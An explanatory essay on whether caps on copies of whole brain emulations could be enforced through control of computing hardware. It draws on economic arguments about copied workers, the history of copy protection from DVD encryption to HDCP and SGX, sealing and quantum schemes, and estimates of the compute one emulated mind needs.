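# Limiting Copies of Emulated Minds Through Control of Computing Hardware

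## Copying emulated minds and the case for a limit

A whole brain emulation, also called an upload or an em, is software that reproduces a particular brain's workings closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has made one of a human being, but people have debated the consequences for more than thirty years. Much of the debate concerns copying, because whoever holds a person as software can copy her like any other file. Several writers expect unlimited copying to push wages down to the lowest that any copy will accept, and to fill the world with minds selected for their willingness to work for so little.

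A limit on copies is the obvious response, but it seems hard to enforce because files are easy to duplicate and hide. Controlling the computing hardware that an emulation needs to run might make enforcement possible. There are no emulations to study, so the evidence on whether this would work comes from neuroscience, economic argument and existing attempts to control chips and copying.

### No human emulation exists

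Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation. Both match a brain's outputs, but only an emulation does so by running the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

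Building an emulation requires recordings of the living brain at work, a map of its wiring made after death from slices tens of nanometres thick, and a computer model fitted to both. For humans, all of these are far off. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to the synapses, the junctions between neurons, is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole brain. Researchers had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Zanichelli and colleagues list simulations approaching human-brain scale, but these test whether the computers can handle the load, using simplified neurons and wiring that was not mapped from any individual's brain.

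Headlines about uploaded flies are somewhat exaggerated. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced a model of more than 125,000 fly neurons driving a virtual body, and The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company's next target is a mouse within two years. According to a Russian account of the demonstration, Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), the measured data in the underlying brain model were which neurons connect and at how many points. Its builders gave every neuron the same firing threshold and time constants, because nobody can measure those cell by cell. After a map of the male fly's nervous system set off a wave of flies "playing" video games in September, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". The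 map omits the strength and delay of each synapse, among much else.

The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had its wiring diagram since 1986, but a researcher in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* says that attempts to emulate its brain activity have failed. Another researcher in the article says that the field has no agreed standard of "good enough". Such work still attracts funding. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new data, though there are doubts about its feasibility. Asimov Press's *Building Brains on a Computer*, a fairly optimistic roadmap, predicts the first human emulation within the next few decades but rules out the next few years. Everything below about emulated workers is therefore conjecture,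 though some of it is carefully reasoned.

### The contract lawyer

Producing a human worker takes nine months of pregnancy and a couple of decades of upbringing and schooling, but copying an emulation requires neither. In *If Uploads Come First*, Robin Hanson (1994) described a machine that reads the state of one emulated brain and writes it into a second while the first keeps running. The two minds are identical at first, then diverge as their experiences differ. The second is a trained adult from the start, so training is paid for once and every later copy benefits, much as with commercial software. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) thought that a population of such minds might double in days or less.

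In his argument about wages, Hanson imagines that someone offers to pay for a copy of an emulated contract lawyer. She doesn't mind either way whether there are more copies of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start with nothing. Hanson supposes that she agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which it would be if wages plus any starting money covered some minimum standard. When wages are well above that minimum, the copy needs no starting money, because the copy can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. The same reasoning applies to each further copy until the wage has dropped to the lowest she will accept.

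In an invented example, a thousand human contract lawyers each earn $400 a day, and every ten extra lawyers lower that wage by a dollar. The humans quit if it falls below $200. The emulated lawyer needs at least $60 a day, including hardware and loan repayments. Her first copies earn nearly $400 and clear their debts quickly. Once there are 2,000 copies, the wage is $200 and the humans begin to leave. Copying stays profitable until the market holds 4,400 lawyers earning $60 each, all of them copies of her. If a second emulated lawyer will work for $50, her copies replace those of the first.

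So it hardly matters that most people would refuse. Hanson's argument requires only a few to accept, as long as there are enough of them that they cannot collude to keep their wages up. He also expected the lowest wage that copies would accept to fall, perhaps to bare subsistence. Lenders would look for capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, and each round of copying would select for minds that find a hard life worth living. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, makes the same argument in terms of hardware. As long as renting computing hardware costs less than an emulation can earn, more copies are made, which raises rents and lowers wages until the two meet.

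Hanson lists several weak points in the argument. A million like-minded workers may do badly at creative work. Jobs that need a body would stay with humans longer, and workers have to learn most trades alongside colleagues, which would slow the spread of copies. A bigger assumption, stated in his title, is that emulations would arrive before software with human-level intelligence. That order looks much less likely in 2026 than it did in 1994. If other software does the lawyer's work for less, the number of her copies would no longer determine the wage.

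Hanson also did not think that falling wages justified a limit. In the invented market, clients get more than four times as much legal work at less than a sixth of the price. He expected total wealth to rise in the same way, so that anyone with a share in the wider economy could come out ahead. He also argued that the copies would have chosen many poorer lives over one rich one. Bostrom, however, argued that an income guarantee for emulations that can reproduce freely would go bankrupt no matter how fast the economy grows. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, add that one person, one vote cannot survive a technology that mass-produces reliable supporters of any cause. They also doubt that the copies' agreement settles much, because one unusually compliant person could copy herself into an enormous exploited underclass, with consent at every step.

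### Doubts about enforcing a limit

Hanson expected voters to demand restrictions anyway, but doubted they would work. Without a world government or strong agreements between states, he argued, some country would allow emulation, and bans elsewhere would only delay the transition. Because hardware would keep getting cheaper during the delay, the change would then be more sudden and the first few people copied would have a larger head start. Even under a world government, he wrote, people might use cryptography to hide their copying.

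He advised politicians under pressure to tax emulations and their copies rather than forbid them, and to pay the proceeds to whoever lost out. Wealth would grow more slowly than with free copying but faster than with none. He acknowledged that governments are bad at identifying losers and that, counted per copy, this is a tax on the poor for the benefit of the relatively rich. He does not mention that a government has to count copies to tax them, and that cryptography hides untaxed copies as well as it hides forbidden ones. A modest tax gives people less reason to hide copies than a ban does, but hidden copies are just as hard to detect.

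Shulman wrote in a parenthetical comment that regulating the emulation market "might be difficult without emulation police officers". He imagined a government saving one well-tested, loyal emulation and running many copies of it, as many as one for every other resident. A fresh copy would replace each one after a short time, before it could change its mind. In *Shulman On Superorgs* Hanson replied that ordinary property rights and contracts would achieve most of what these police would, and more cheaply, since an emulation can agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists. But he granted that copies would still need someone to protect them from theft and enslavement.

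If emulated police enforced a copy limit, the law would have to exempt them from it, because the officers are copies of one mind, in numbers that rival the population they watch. Whoever controlled the saved mind from which the officers are copied would also hold a good deal of power. These are reasons to ask how far chips and records could enforce the limit before turning to an emulated police force.

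### Four rules a regime might enforce

These writers discuss limits in general terms without drafting specific rules. At least four rules are possible, and they protect different things. A rule against copying without consent protects a person from theft of her mind, but it doesn't limit numbers, so the willing lawyer can keep making copies. A cap per mind stops any one person from filling a profession or an electorate with copies. A cap on all running copies limits the whole emulated population. A cap on total subjective time limits the combined time that all emulations experience. This differs from a head count because emulations can run at different speeds. An emulation running at speed 10 experiences ten days, and can do ten days' work, in one calendar day.

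Each rule must define what counts as a copy. The entries below give the definitions that seem most natural, but a legislature could choose others.

| Rule | Backups | Paused files | Copies that have diverged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copy without consent | Lawful if she agreed to the backup and to the terms for restoring it | Nobody can ask a paused mind, so she must consent to a restart in advance | Each decides about her own further copies; the original cannot consent for her |
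| Cap per mind | Free until someone runs them | Free; pausing one copy opens a place for another | The hard case: the law must decide whether they are still the same mind |
| Cap on all running copies | Free until someone runs them | Free; pausing opens a place | Count one each, whoever they have become |
| Cap on total subjective time | Use none | Use none | Use time like any other emulation |

The biggest problem for a cap per mind is that copies diverge. Suppose the lawyer is allowed ten copies and makes them in January. By December, one has moved into tax law and another no longer speaks to the rest. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, leave open whether even an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one. If the law declares the ten to be new people after a year, the lawyer and each of her copies may make ten more. The family can then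 grow elevenfold a year and pass 1.7 million after six years. If the law always counts them as her copies, someone has to keep records of their descent indefinitely.

The cap per mind also does little to protect wages once several people are willing to copy themselves. With a limit of 500 copies each, nine lawyers who would all work for $60 can supply 4,500 copies between them, enough to push the wage in the invented market back to its floor. A cap on all running copies works better in that case, because 500 copies working alongside the thousand humans leave the wage at $350. But each copy would still work for $60, so whoever controls the 500 places could collect up to $290 a day from each copy. If the regime lets hardware owners collect that money, it protects the human lawyers but does nothing for the emulated ones. Faster copies can get around this cap too, since 500 of them running at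 a little under speed 9 do the work of 4,400 lawyers.

Only the cap on subjective time closes that gap, but it still allows a practice that many people would find disturbing. Shulman describes saving an emulation when she is most alert, then starting a fresh copy from that file for each short task and deleting the copy afterwards. If each task takes an hour, 8,760 short-lived copies fill one place over a year. This counts as one running copy throughout under both head-count caps, and as one year under the subjective-time cap. Preventing the practice would require a separate rule about creating and deleting copies.

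### Why hardware is a candidate control point

An emulated mind can earn wages and have experiences only while a computer is running it. Someone can hide a mind file on a drive in a drawer, but a hundred copies do no more work than one until each has a computer to run on. Shulman and Bostrom note in passing that software reproduces easily "provided computer hardware is available". Elsewhere, Bostrom and Shulman go further and want society to be able to govern any hardware that could host a mind, including private computers.

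Compute means computing power, usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the number of additions and multiplications a machine performs each second. The word can also mean the total computation done over a period. Accelerators are chips that perform many such operations in parallel, and the most familiar kind is the graphics processor, or GPU. A data centre is a building that houses such machines, often thousands of them, with the power, cooling and fast connections they need. One accelerator can already run a simplified model of an insect's nervous system. For brains on a mammal's scale, Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory and the speed of the links between chips become limiting before arithmetic does. That suggests that early human emulations would need many chips wired closely together, which are harder to conceal than a file. Concealing the hardware would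 become easier as chips improved.

Limiting copies through hardware would involve several separate tasks. Copy protection is meant to keep the mind file from spreading. Inspectors need an estimate of the compute one mind requires, so they know which machines are too small to matter. A chip registry records who holds each controlled chip and where, and metering records or limits how much work the chip does. Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware about the software loaded on it. Where a chip cannot provide one, workload classification tries to infer the kind of program from outside signs such as power use. Inspectors then have to count copies without reading the minds, and somebody has to search for hidden farms, which are sites that run emulations on unregistered or falsely declared machines. A cap on subjective time requires the least knowledge of who is running. Shulman and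 Bostrom cite Hanson's estimate that doubling an emulation's speed should require roughly twice as much hardware. If so, chip-hours are a fair proxy for subjective time, once inspectors can tell emulations from other programs. Consent rules and the cap per mind also require knowing whose mind is on the chip, which metering does not record.

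## Copy protection for a mind file

The simplest way to limit copies would be to make the mind file useless to anyone without permission to run it. Film studios and software companies have spent decades trying to do this with their products through digital rights management (DRM). If DRM were reliable, a copy cap would need far fewer inspectors and chip records. However, DRM has a poor record for anything sold to the general public, though it has done better where the seller also controlled a machine that the customer needed.

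### How the locks work

In a typical system, the customer receives an encrypted file and a licence that sets out what she may do with it. An approved player, which may be a device or a program, holds the key and decrypts the file only as the licence allows. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (Biddle, England and colleagues, 2002) gives examples of terms the industry was then considering, such as "play once" and "play on these three hosts". A licence to run a mind on at most ten machines would cap copies in the same way.

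The seller also needs a way to respond if somebody extracts the key from a player. The seller can revoke the key by preparing new files that it will not open, but revocation does not protect files already sold.

Encryption normally protects a message from outsiders, and the sender trusts the recipient. Digital rights management (DRM) has to protect a file from the customer who receives it. The customer has both the encrypted file and a player containing the key, and has unlimited time to search for that key. A company hosting an emulation would be in the same position. Unless its computers could work on data that stays encrypted, which is still extremely slow, the company would have to decrypt the mind to run it, so the key would have to be on its premises.

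### The darknet argument

Biddle and colleagues, who all worked at Microsoft, assumed that some fraction of users will get any widely distributed work in a form they can copy, that people will copy it if they can and if it interests them, and that fast connections link those people together. They concluded that anything popular will leak, after which users will supply each other and copy protection on the remaining copies will hardly matter. They called the resulting network the darknet, and included in it discs passed between friends as well as file-sharing programs. Freedom to Tinker (2002), a technology policy blog, concluded that copy protection has to be perfect where file sharing is widespread, because one unprotected copy is enough to supply everyone who wants it.

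The argument depends mostly on the first assumption. The evidence for it was that people had broken every software copy-protection system deployed up to then. The paper distinguishes breaks that spread from breaks that stay local. In a "break once, break everywhere" system, whoever defeats one player can give others the means to defeat theirs. A better design confines the damage to a single player, but the attacker still gets every file that player could open.

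Biddle and colleagues thought legal action could slow the darknet by targeting its central index, as it had with the music-sharing service Napster. Sharing would then move to overlapping circles of friends, which are hard to police and need very few members to supply the most popular titles. Weak copy protection would be good enough only if the circles were isolated from each other.

The argument covers works distributed to thousands or millions of practically anonymous customers and does not address military, industrial or personal secrets. A single backup kept in a vault is a secret of this kind, while the 4,400 copies of the contract lawyer, which work for different firms, are closer to a film on general release. A leak would be less certain if all her copies were held by two or three hosts who had signed contracts with her, which is a reason to combine copy protection with a limit on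 who may host emulations.

### What failed, and how soon

DVD players went on sale in Japan in late 1996, and the encryption on the discs lasted about three years. In late October 1999, according to *Cryptography in Home Entertainment*, a 15-year-old named Jon Johansen released a program that decrypted them, with most of the code coming from anonymous contacts. The secret keys soon circulated online. Schneier (1999), in *DVD Encryption Broken*, thought that nobody should be surprised, least of all the entertainment industry. Yet DVDs sold far better than the industry had expected. A film studio can tolerate a leak if enough people still buy the disc, but sales would not make up for the harm to a person whose mind has leaked.

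The high-definition discs that followed used a system named AACS, which had revocation built in. They went on sale in 2006, and by that December people were unlocking individual discs. The first player key leaked in February 2007 and took three months to revoke, partly because the licence terms gave player manufacturers ninety days' notice. *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports that the first discs to reject the leaked keys were due in shops on 22 May, but a company in Antigua updated its software to copy them on 17 May. The company had apparently extracted a key from a different player and kept it secret and unused until the revocation. Anyone with several keys in reserve can do this repeatedly.

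Revocation also hurts honest customers. Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) points out that blacklisting a leaked software player would have stopped it from playing discs for people who had broken no law. The harm would be worse for emulated minds, because if a host's key leaks and that key also controls whether the host's emulations may run, revoking it stops all of them.

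HDCP, which Intel developed, encrypts the video signal on the cable between a player and a television. Its central authority generated every device's private key from one master key. In September 2010 somebody posted the master key online, and Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol* reports that Intel confirmed it as genuine two days after the news broke. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* explains that the leak defeated the scheme completely, because anybody with the master key can work out the keys of existing devices and make valid ones for unlicensed devices. Researchers had shown in 2001 how to reconstruct the master key from a modest number of device keys, so the scheme had been unsound in theory for nearly a decade. A system for controlling copies of minds that relied on a single signing key would be vulnerable to the same kind of leak.

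Software for playing 4K Blu-ray discs on PCs depended on Intel's SGX, a trusted execution environment meant to keep secrets from the computer's owner. Researchers have reported new attacks on SGX almost every year, as *LURK-T* (2025), a paper on protecting the keys of web servers, notes in passing. But the discs stopped playing on newer PCs because Intel chose to leave SGX out of its 11th-generation Core processors and later ones. Intel now tells customers that those machines cannot play the discs, and CyberLink, which makes the player software, called the removal a substantial challenge. TechPowerUp's *Intel and Windows 11 Deprecating SGX Breaks 4K Blu-ray Playback* (2022) suggested that the problem took a while to be noticed because few people with a modern PC also own a Blu-ray drive. Emulations tied to a discontinued chip would depend on a dwindling stock of old machines to keep running.

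### Where copy protection has held

Games consoles have resisted piracy better than discs. The manufacturer designs the hardware, approves every program and runs the online service, from which it can ban a modified machine. Microsoft's Xbox One went on sale in 2013 and stayed free of widespread piracy for roughly a decade. Nintendo was less successful with the Switch, which went on sale in March 2017. By April 2018 researchers had published a flaw that no software update could repair, and Nintendo had to change the hardware in later units.

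A company that runs an online-only service keeps part of the program on its own servers, so customers never have a complete program to copy, although fans of some online games have written replacement servers. An emulation could protect herself similarly by running only on computers she trusts and meeting clients over video calls. This protects her for as long as she can trust whoever runs those computers.

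Anti-tampering software such as Denuvo has often kept a new PC game uncracked for weeks or months. Publishers will pay for that delay because a game earns much of its revenue soon after release. A delay of a few months would be worth much less to a person whose mind is in the file.

The closest precedent for a copy cap is the concurrent-user licence, also called a floating licence. Suppose a firm with 200 engineers buys 50 seats of a design program. All 200 may install it, but each copy must request a seat from a licence server on the firm's network when it starts. If all 50 seats are taken, the next engineer has to wait until a colleague quits the program. Running copies contact the server every few minutes so that it can reclaim the seat of any copy that has crashed. Installed copies that aren't running don't take up seats, just as stored mind files wouldn't count towards a cap on running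 copies.

The technical protection in these licences is fairly weak. A firm could alter the program to skip the check, or set up a second server with the same licence. Most firms don't, because the vendor can audit them and sue. Biddle and colleagues similarly argue that companies in general mostly try to stay legal and that they police their own networks. So a floating licence would suit a copy cap on large, identifiable hosts with a lot to lose, but it would do nothing about a hidden server farm.

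### How a mind differs from a film

Pirating a film costs the studio some sales, but Bostrom and Shulman compare pirating a mind to kidnapping and human trafficking. Hanson warned in 1994 that pirates who stole one copy of an emulation might torture millions of copies into working as slaves. He expected emulations to be somewhat paranoid as a result. They might prefer physical bodies with skulls that self-destruct when someone breaks in, and they might be wary of travelling as data without strong cryptography.

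Police would presumably put far more effort into such a crime than into file sharing, and fewer ordinary people would want any part in it. But the potential gain is also larger. Bostrom and Shulman think that a state's wealth might consist largely of the skills in its digital minds, and that the state could lose it in a single theft. The assumption that people will copy whatever interests them therefore seems weaker here for the general public, but not for a hostile government or a criminal employer.

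Unlike a stolen film, a stolen emulation can refuse to work, do the work badly or try to alert someone. However, her captor can restore her to the moment before she refused and try a different approach, as often as he likes. Under a copy cap, the emulation may also help break the law herself, a problem DRM has never faced with other files. If a contract lawyer capped at 500 copies wants one more, she has no reason to resist being copied, and she may know where to find an unprotected backup.

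The difference that most favours a regulator is the cost of the hardware. According to Biddle and colleagues, the darknet needs a way to introduce new works, a network to carry them, devices to play them, a search tool and storage. Playback devices were widespread by 2002, but computers able to run an emulation may be scarce at first.

The leak of the HDCP master key is a partial precedent for limiting copies through hardware. *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (Schneier 2010) quotes an assessment that the leak might not lead to piracy as quickly as the cracking of DVD protection had. DVDs could be unlocked with software alone, but exploiting the HDCP key required custom hardware, which somebody would have to build and sell on the black market. Large file sizes also hinder copying, though perhaps not for long. In 2002, only determined people downloaded films, but a few years later it was common.

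Biddle and colleagues considered policing the devices themselves and thought it hopeless. The proposal was to make every player look for a hidden mark in a film and refuse to play it without a licence. They objected that people could strip out the marks, that all the detectors would typically share a secret key that would soon leak, and that buyers would prefer a device without a detector. On a PC, the owner could replace the detector software. Detectors built into hardware would be useless within days, but people keep hardware for years. These objections apply almost as strongly to a chip that tries to recognise a forbidden mind by a mark in its file. They are much weaker against a rule about who may own enough chips to run any mind, because that rule doesn't depend on recognising the file.

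The hardware advantage shrinks with time because a leaked mind file remains usable indefinitely while computers get cheaper. Revocation doesn't work on a copy whose lock has been removed. The stolen lawyer's knowledge of the law would go out of date, but she could update it by studying. Copy protection for minds would therefore have to last many decades, far longer than the three years that DVD encryption lasted.

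### Sealing a mind inside its own hardware

Some proposals build the protection into the emulation's own software. In *Secure homes for digital people*, Christiano (2021) sketched how an emulation might keep some control over her life even when a hostile host has all her code. She lives in a simple virtual "home", where she decides what to see and hear and can pause herself at will. Cryptographers obfuscate the mind and the home together, scrambling the combined program so that it still runs but reveals nothing useful about its inner workings. Each time it runs, the program encrypts and signs the updated state of her mind, and it will only continue from a state with a valid signature, so the host can run her but cannot read or edit her. The scheme assumes that nobody has kept an unprotected copy.

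Obfuscation is currently too slow to be practical. Christiano put the slowdown at something like a factor of ten billion. He suggested obfuscating only a small controller, which would supervise a much larger computation on encrypted data. He guessed that computing on encrypted data might eventually be a hundred to a thousand times slower than normal. With further tricks, he would not be surprised if the overall slowdown fell to a factor of two, though he also found 10 or 10,000 plausible. These are informed guesses, and nobody has tried these methods on a program resembling a brain.

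Even a doubling of hardware costs would matter in the labour market described earlier. Suppose that half of the contract lawyer's $60 a day pays for hardware. Sealing her would raise that half to $60 and her minimum wage to $90, so an unsealed rival who works for $60 would take her clients. Christiano expected the method to remain too expensive for most digital people.

Obfuscation also leaves the host free to copy the sealed program and give each copy different inputs. No ordinary computer can prevent this by itself, so Christiano added a small tamper-resistant chip with a secret key and a counter. The chip signs each new input together with the current count, then adds one to the count. The sealed mind advances only if the signature and the count are right. Suppose she has reached step 500 and the host gets a signature for one input. To give a second copy a different input, he would need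 another signature for step 500, but the chip's counter is already at 501. If she wants to be copied, she accepts the public key of a second chip, ideally one that the manufacturer has vouched for.

A trusted third party could replace the chip, but every new input would require a round trip to that party. Christiano also described a version with simpler devices, each of which holds two secrets and can reveal only one. Each step uses up a hundred devices, and the input determines which secret each one reveals. Repeating the step with a different input would require the other secret from some of those devices, which they can no longer reveal.

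This design is close to a hardware cap on copies, because whoever issues the chips can limit the number of diverging copies. But it is meant for people who don't want copies. Someone who does want them can keep an unsealed file, so the law would have to make sealing compulsory.

Even compulsory sealing would leave some copies uncounted. The chip prevents a second copy from receiving different inputs, but it doesn't prevent a host from replaying the same signed inputs on another machine. The replayed copy does no new work, so it doesn't affect wages. But on Bostrom and Shulman's view, running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience, so a captor could make an emulated mind live through the same bad hour indefinitely.

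Restoring a backup is also awkward, because the chip's counter has advanced since she made it. The backup can catch up only by replaying every signed input since then, so it is useless if the host has lost those inputs or won't hand them over. The seal also doesn't stop the host from deleting her or leaving her paused forever. Christiano pointed out that someone might still persuade her to reveal her own code, or try trillions of malicious inputs until one exposed a flaw in the home's software.

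A cruder design would load the emulated mind onto a dedicated chip and then blow a fuse to block outside writes to the chip's memory. The mind could still learn, but nobody could edit it. To prevent copying, the chip would also have to block outside reads, which would make it impossible to back up the mind or move it to a new chip when the old one wore out.

She might instead count her own copies. Each copy would regularly post a fingerprint of its state to a public ledger, and would refuse to continue if the ledger listed too many others. Copies that were still identical would post the same fingerprint and count as one. A captor could hide the other copies by showing her a convincing fake ledger.

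### Quantum copy protection

Most of these designs need either tamper-resistant hardware or a trusted outsider, because no law of physics stops anyone from copying ordinary bits. But no process can duplicate an unknown quantum state, a result known as the no-cloning theorem. In *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money* (2009), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that a seller could in principle issue a program as a quantum state that the buyer can run but cannot use to make a second working version, as long as the buyer cannot learn the program's behaviour from its inputs and outputs. His general proof, though, relied on an idealised black box that nobody knows how to build, and his concrete proposals covered only very simple programs, such as one that checks a password.

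An emulation would be an enormous program, and running it as a protected quantum program would take an equally enormous quantum computer. A more basic problem is that scanning a brain or saving a backup produces ordinary data. Someone could convert the mind file into a protected quantum program, but any ordinary copy left over would be as easy to duplicate as before.

Christiano's quantum proposal is less demanding. It runs the emulation on ordinary computers and replaces the counter chip with a small quantum computer that holds a secret nobody can duplicate. He gave at least 85% odds that something like this could work, but warned that it needed new ideas and was much less certain than the rest of his scheme. The protection begins only when the emulation sets up the secret, so anyone with an earlier copy could start many minds from it, each with its own secret.

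## Computing power needed per emulated mind

Because copy protection will not hold everywhere, anyone enforcing a copy cap through hardware needs to know how much computing power one emulated mind requires. Published estimates for a human brain range from about 10¹³ operations per second, which a gaming PC can reach, to 10⁴³, which no computer can reach. The estimates differ mostly because neuroscience has not settled how much biological detail the software must track to behave like the person.

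### Estimates by level of detail

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) lists eleven levels of detail at which a brain might be emulated. For most of them, it estimates the computing power needed by multiplying the number of items the software must track by the operations needed to update each item and the number of updates per second. The estimates for five of the levels show the range.

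| What the software tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| Each neuron's spikes (brief electrical pulses) and each connection | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrical state of each small segment of each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² |
| The same, plus about a hundred chemicals per segment | 1,000,000 | 10²⁵ |
| Individual molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |

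Going from spikes to electrical segments requires 10,000 times as much arithmetic, because the equations are much longer and the software solves them ten times as often, but only a quarter more memory. The numbers are rough. Multiplying the entries for the spiking level (10¹⁵ connections, ten operations each, a thousand updates a second) gives 10¹⁹, ten times the printed total. Sandberg and Bostrom called their estimates "quite debatable", but they wanted to know when emulation might arrive, and they reckoned that a factor of ten shifts the date by only about five years. A tenfold error matters more for a copy cap, because it changes the estimate of how many minds a site can run from ten to a hundred.

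In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated the computing power a machine would need to perform tasks as well as a brain does. He consulted more than thirty experts and compared several methods. One adds up the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms. Another scales up from a part that software can already imitate, such as the retina, and a third derives an upper limit from the brain's energy use. He found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ floating-point operations per second plausible, thought 10¹⁵ more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at under 10%. He also warned that his choice of experts may have biased the estimate downwards.

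An emulation probably needs more than that, because it must also reproduce one person's memories and temperament. So 10¹⁵ looks like a low but possible estimate for an emulated person.

Zanichelli and colleagues call the computing requirements "radically uncertain" and consider two models. In the simpler one, each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold. In the other, each neuron has five segments with equations for the flow of ions through its membrane, and its synapses strengthen or weaken with recent use. They conclude that emulating a human brain with either model would take a very large cluster, but not one larger than Colossus, which the AI company xAI built from 100,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators and which has a theoretical peak of about 10²⁰ operations a second. Both models leave out the brain's non-neuronal cells, its slower chemical signals and the lasting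 changes in synapses that store new memories, so an emulated person would not retain anything new they learned.

Asimov Press estimates that a simple neuron needs one to ten million operations a second, or about 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ for 86 billion neurons, which is close to the 2008 figure for spiking neurons. If a regulator had to pick one number today, 10¹⁸ would be defensible, but a thousandfold error in either direction would not be surprising.

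### Why memory may run out before arithmetic

The computer also has to store the state of every synapse, fetch it whenever it changes, and carry each spike to thousands of other neurons, many of them on different chips. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025), Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues placed about 2.5 billion synapses on each 64-gigabyte accelerator of an Italian supercomputer. At that density, the human brain's synapses, commonly estimated at 100 trillion, would occupy about 40,000 accelerators, however slowly the emulation ran. Asimov Press estimates that the simplest neuron model would require 20,000 GPUs and expects them to spend most of their time moving data.

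Simulating a brain can leave most of a computer's arithmetic capacity unused. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion simplified neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of the separate computers, called nodes, that make up LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The simulation sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, about 1% of those nodes' theoretical maximum. One reason is that spikes produce messages averaging 357 bytes, while the network links work best with packets of several kilobytes. Feng and colleagues therefore bundle messages heading the same way.

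These simulations also save memory by regenerating synapses from a formula when needed instead of storing them all. This works because brain scans supply only the broad pattern of the wiring, so the software can fill in the rest arbitrarily. An emulation could not use this method, because a particular person's synapses hold her memories, which no formula can regenerate. Sandberg and Bostrom considered an earlier simulation of this kind ill suited to emulation.

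Even when an emulation fits in memory, its speed is limited by how fast the processor can read that memory. Each LineShine processor has 32 gigabytes of fast memory and can read about 4 terabytes a second, so reading all of it takes about 8 milliseconds. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a conventional simulation updates every neuron and synapse for each 0.1 milliseconds of brain time. A simulation that filled the fast memory would therefore run at least 80 times slower than real time, however fast the processor could calculate.

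This imbalance has been growing because peak arithmetic speed has roughly tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Event-driven software would help, because it updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues think it could reduce the computing power needed to emulate a whole brain by a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten), though the saving shrinks in dense networks where neurons fire often. Different chips would also help. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) describes processors with their own local memory, which they can reach orders of magnitude faster than off-chip memory.

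### Copies times speed

Whatever one mind turns out to cost, a simple bound applies to any site:

copies × speed × cost of one mind at real time ≤ usable compute

"Usable" means what the chips deliver in practice, which may be far below the figure on the data sheet. If the copies run at different speeds, the sum of those speeds replaces the first two terms.

Suppose a site can run at most 1,000 copies at normal speed. It could instead run 500 copies at twice that speed or, in theory, one copy at 1,000 times normal speed. Each arrangement produces 1,000 years of experience per calendar year. A limit on compute therefore limits total subjective time, but not the number of copies. If every copy had a vote, the site's owner could run a million copies at a thousandth of normal speed, and each would still have enough time to vote because it would experience about 86 seconds a day.

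Copies can be traded for speed only within limits. At speed 1,000, a machine has a tenth of a microsecond to simulate 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, but on LineShine a message takes about one microsecond to reach a neighbouring node. Most nerve signals take longer than 0.1 milliseconds to arrive, which gives the software some slack, but a mind spread across thousands of chips will still reach a speed beyond which adding chips does not make it faster. At low speeds, the limit is storage, because the host must keep the state of every copy. It can rotate copies through fast memory and keep the rest on disks, but loading and saving them takes time. Real sites would therefore fall below the bound.

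### What a 100-megawatt site could run

The standard chip here is the H100, which performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory and draws up to 700 watts. A reasonable assumption is that the rest of the server, the network and the cooling together draw the same again, for a total of 1.4 kilowatts per chip. A site with 100 megawatts of power could then supply about 71,000 chips. The table applies the 2008 estimates to that site, first counting only arithmetic and then only memory.

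| Level of detail | Chips per mind (arithmetic) | Power per mind (arithmetic) | Minds at real time (arithmetic) | Chips per mind (memory) | Minds that fit (memory) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons, 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1.4 kW | 71,000 | 625 | 114 |
| Spiking neurons, 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 71 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Electrical segments, 10²² | 10 million | 14 GW | 0 | 125,000 | 0 |

On arithmetic alone, the site could run as many minds as there are people in a small city, as many as in a large office, or less than one at normal speed, depending on the estimate of computing power per mind. At 10²², it could run one mind about 140 times slower than real time, so an eight-hour working day would take nearly seven weeks.

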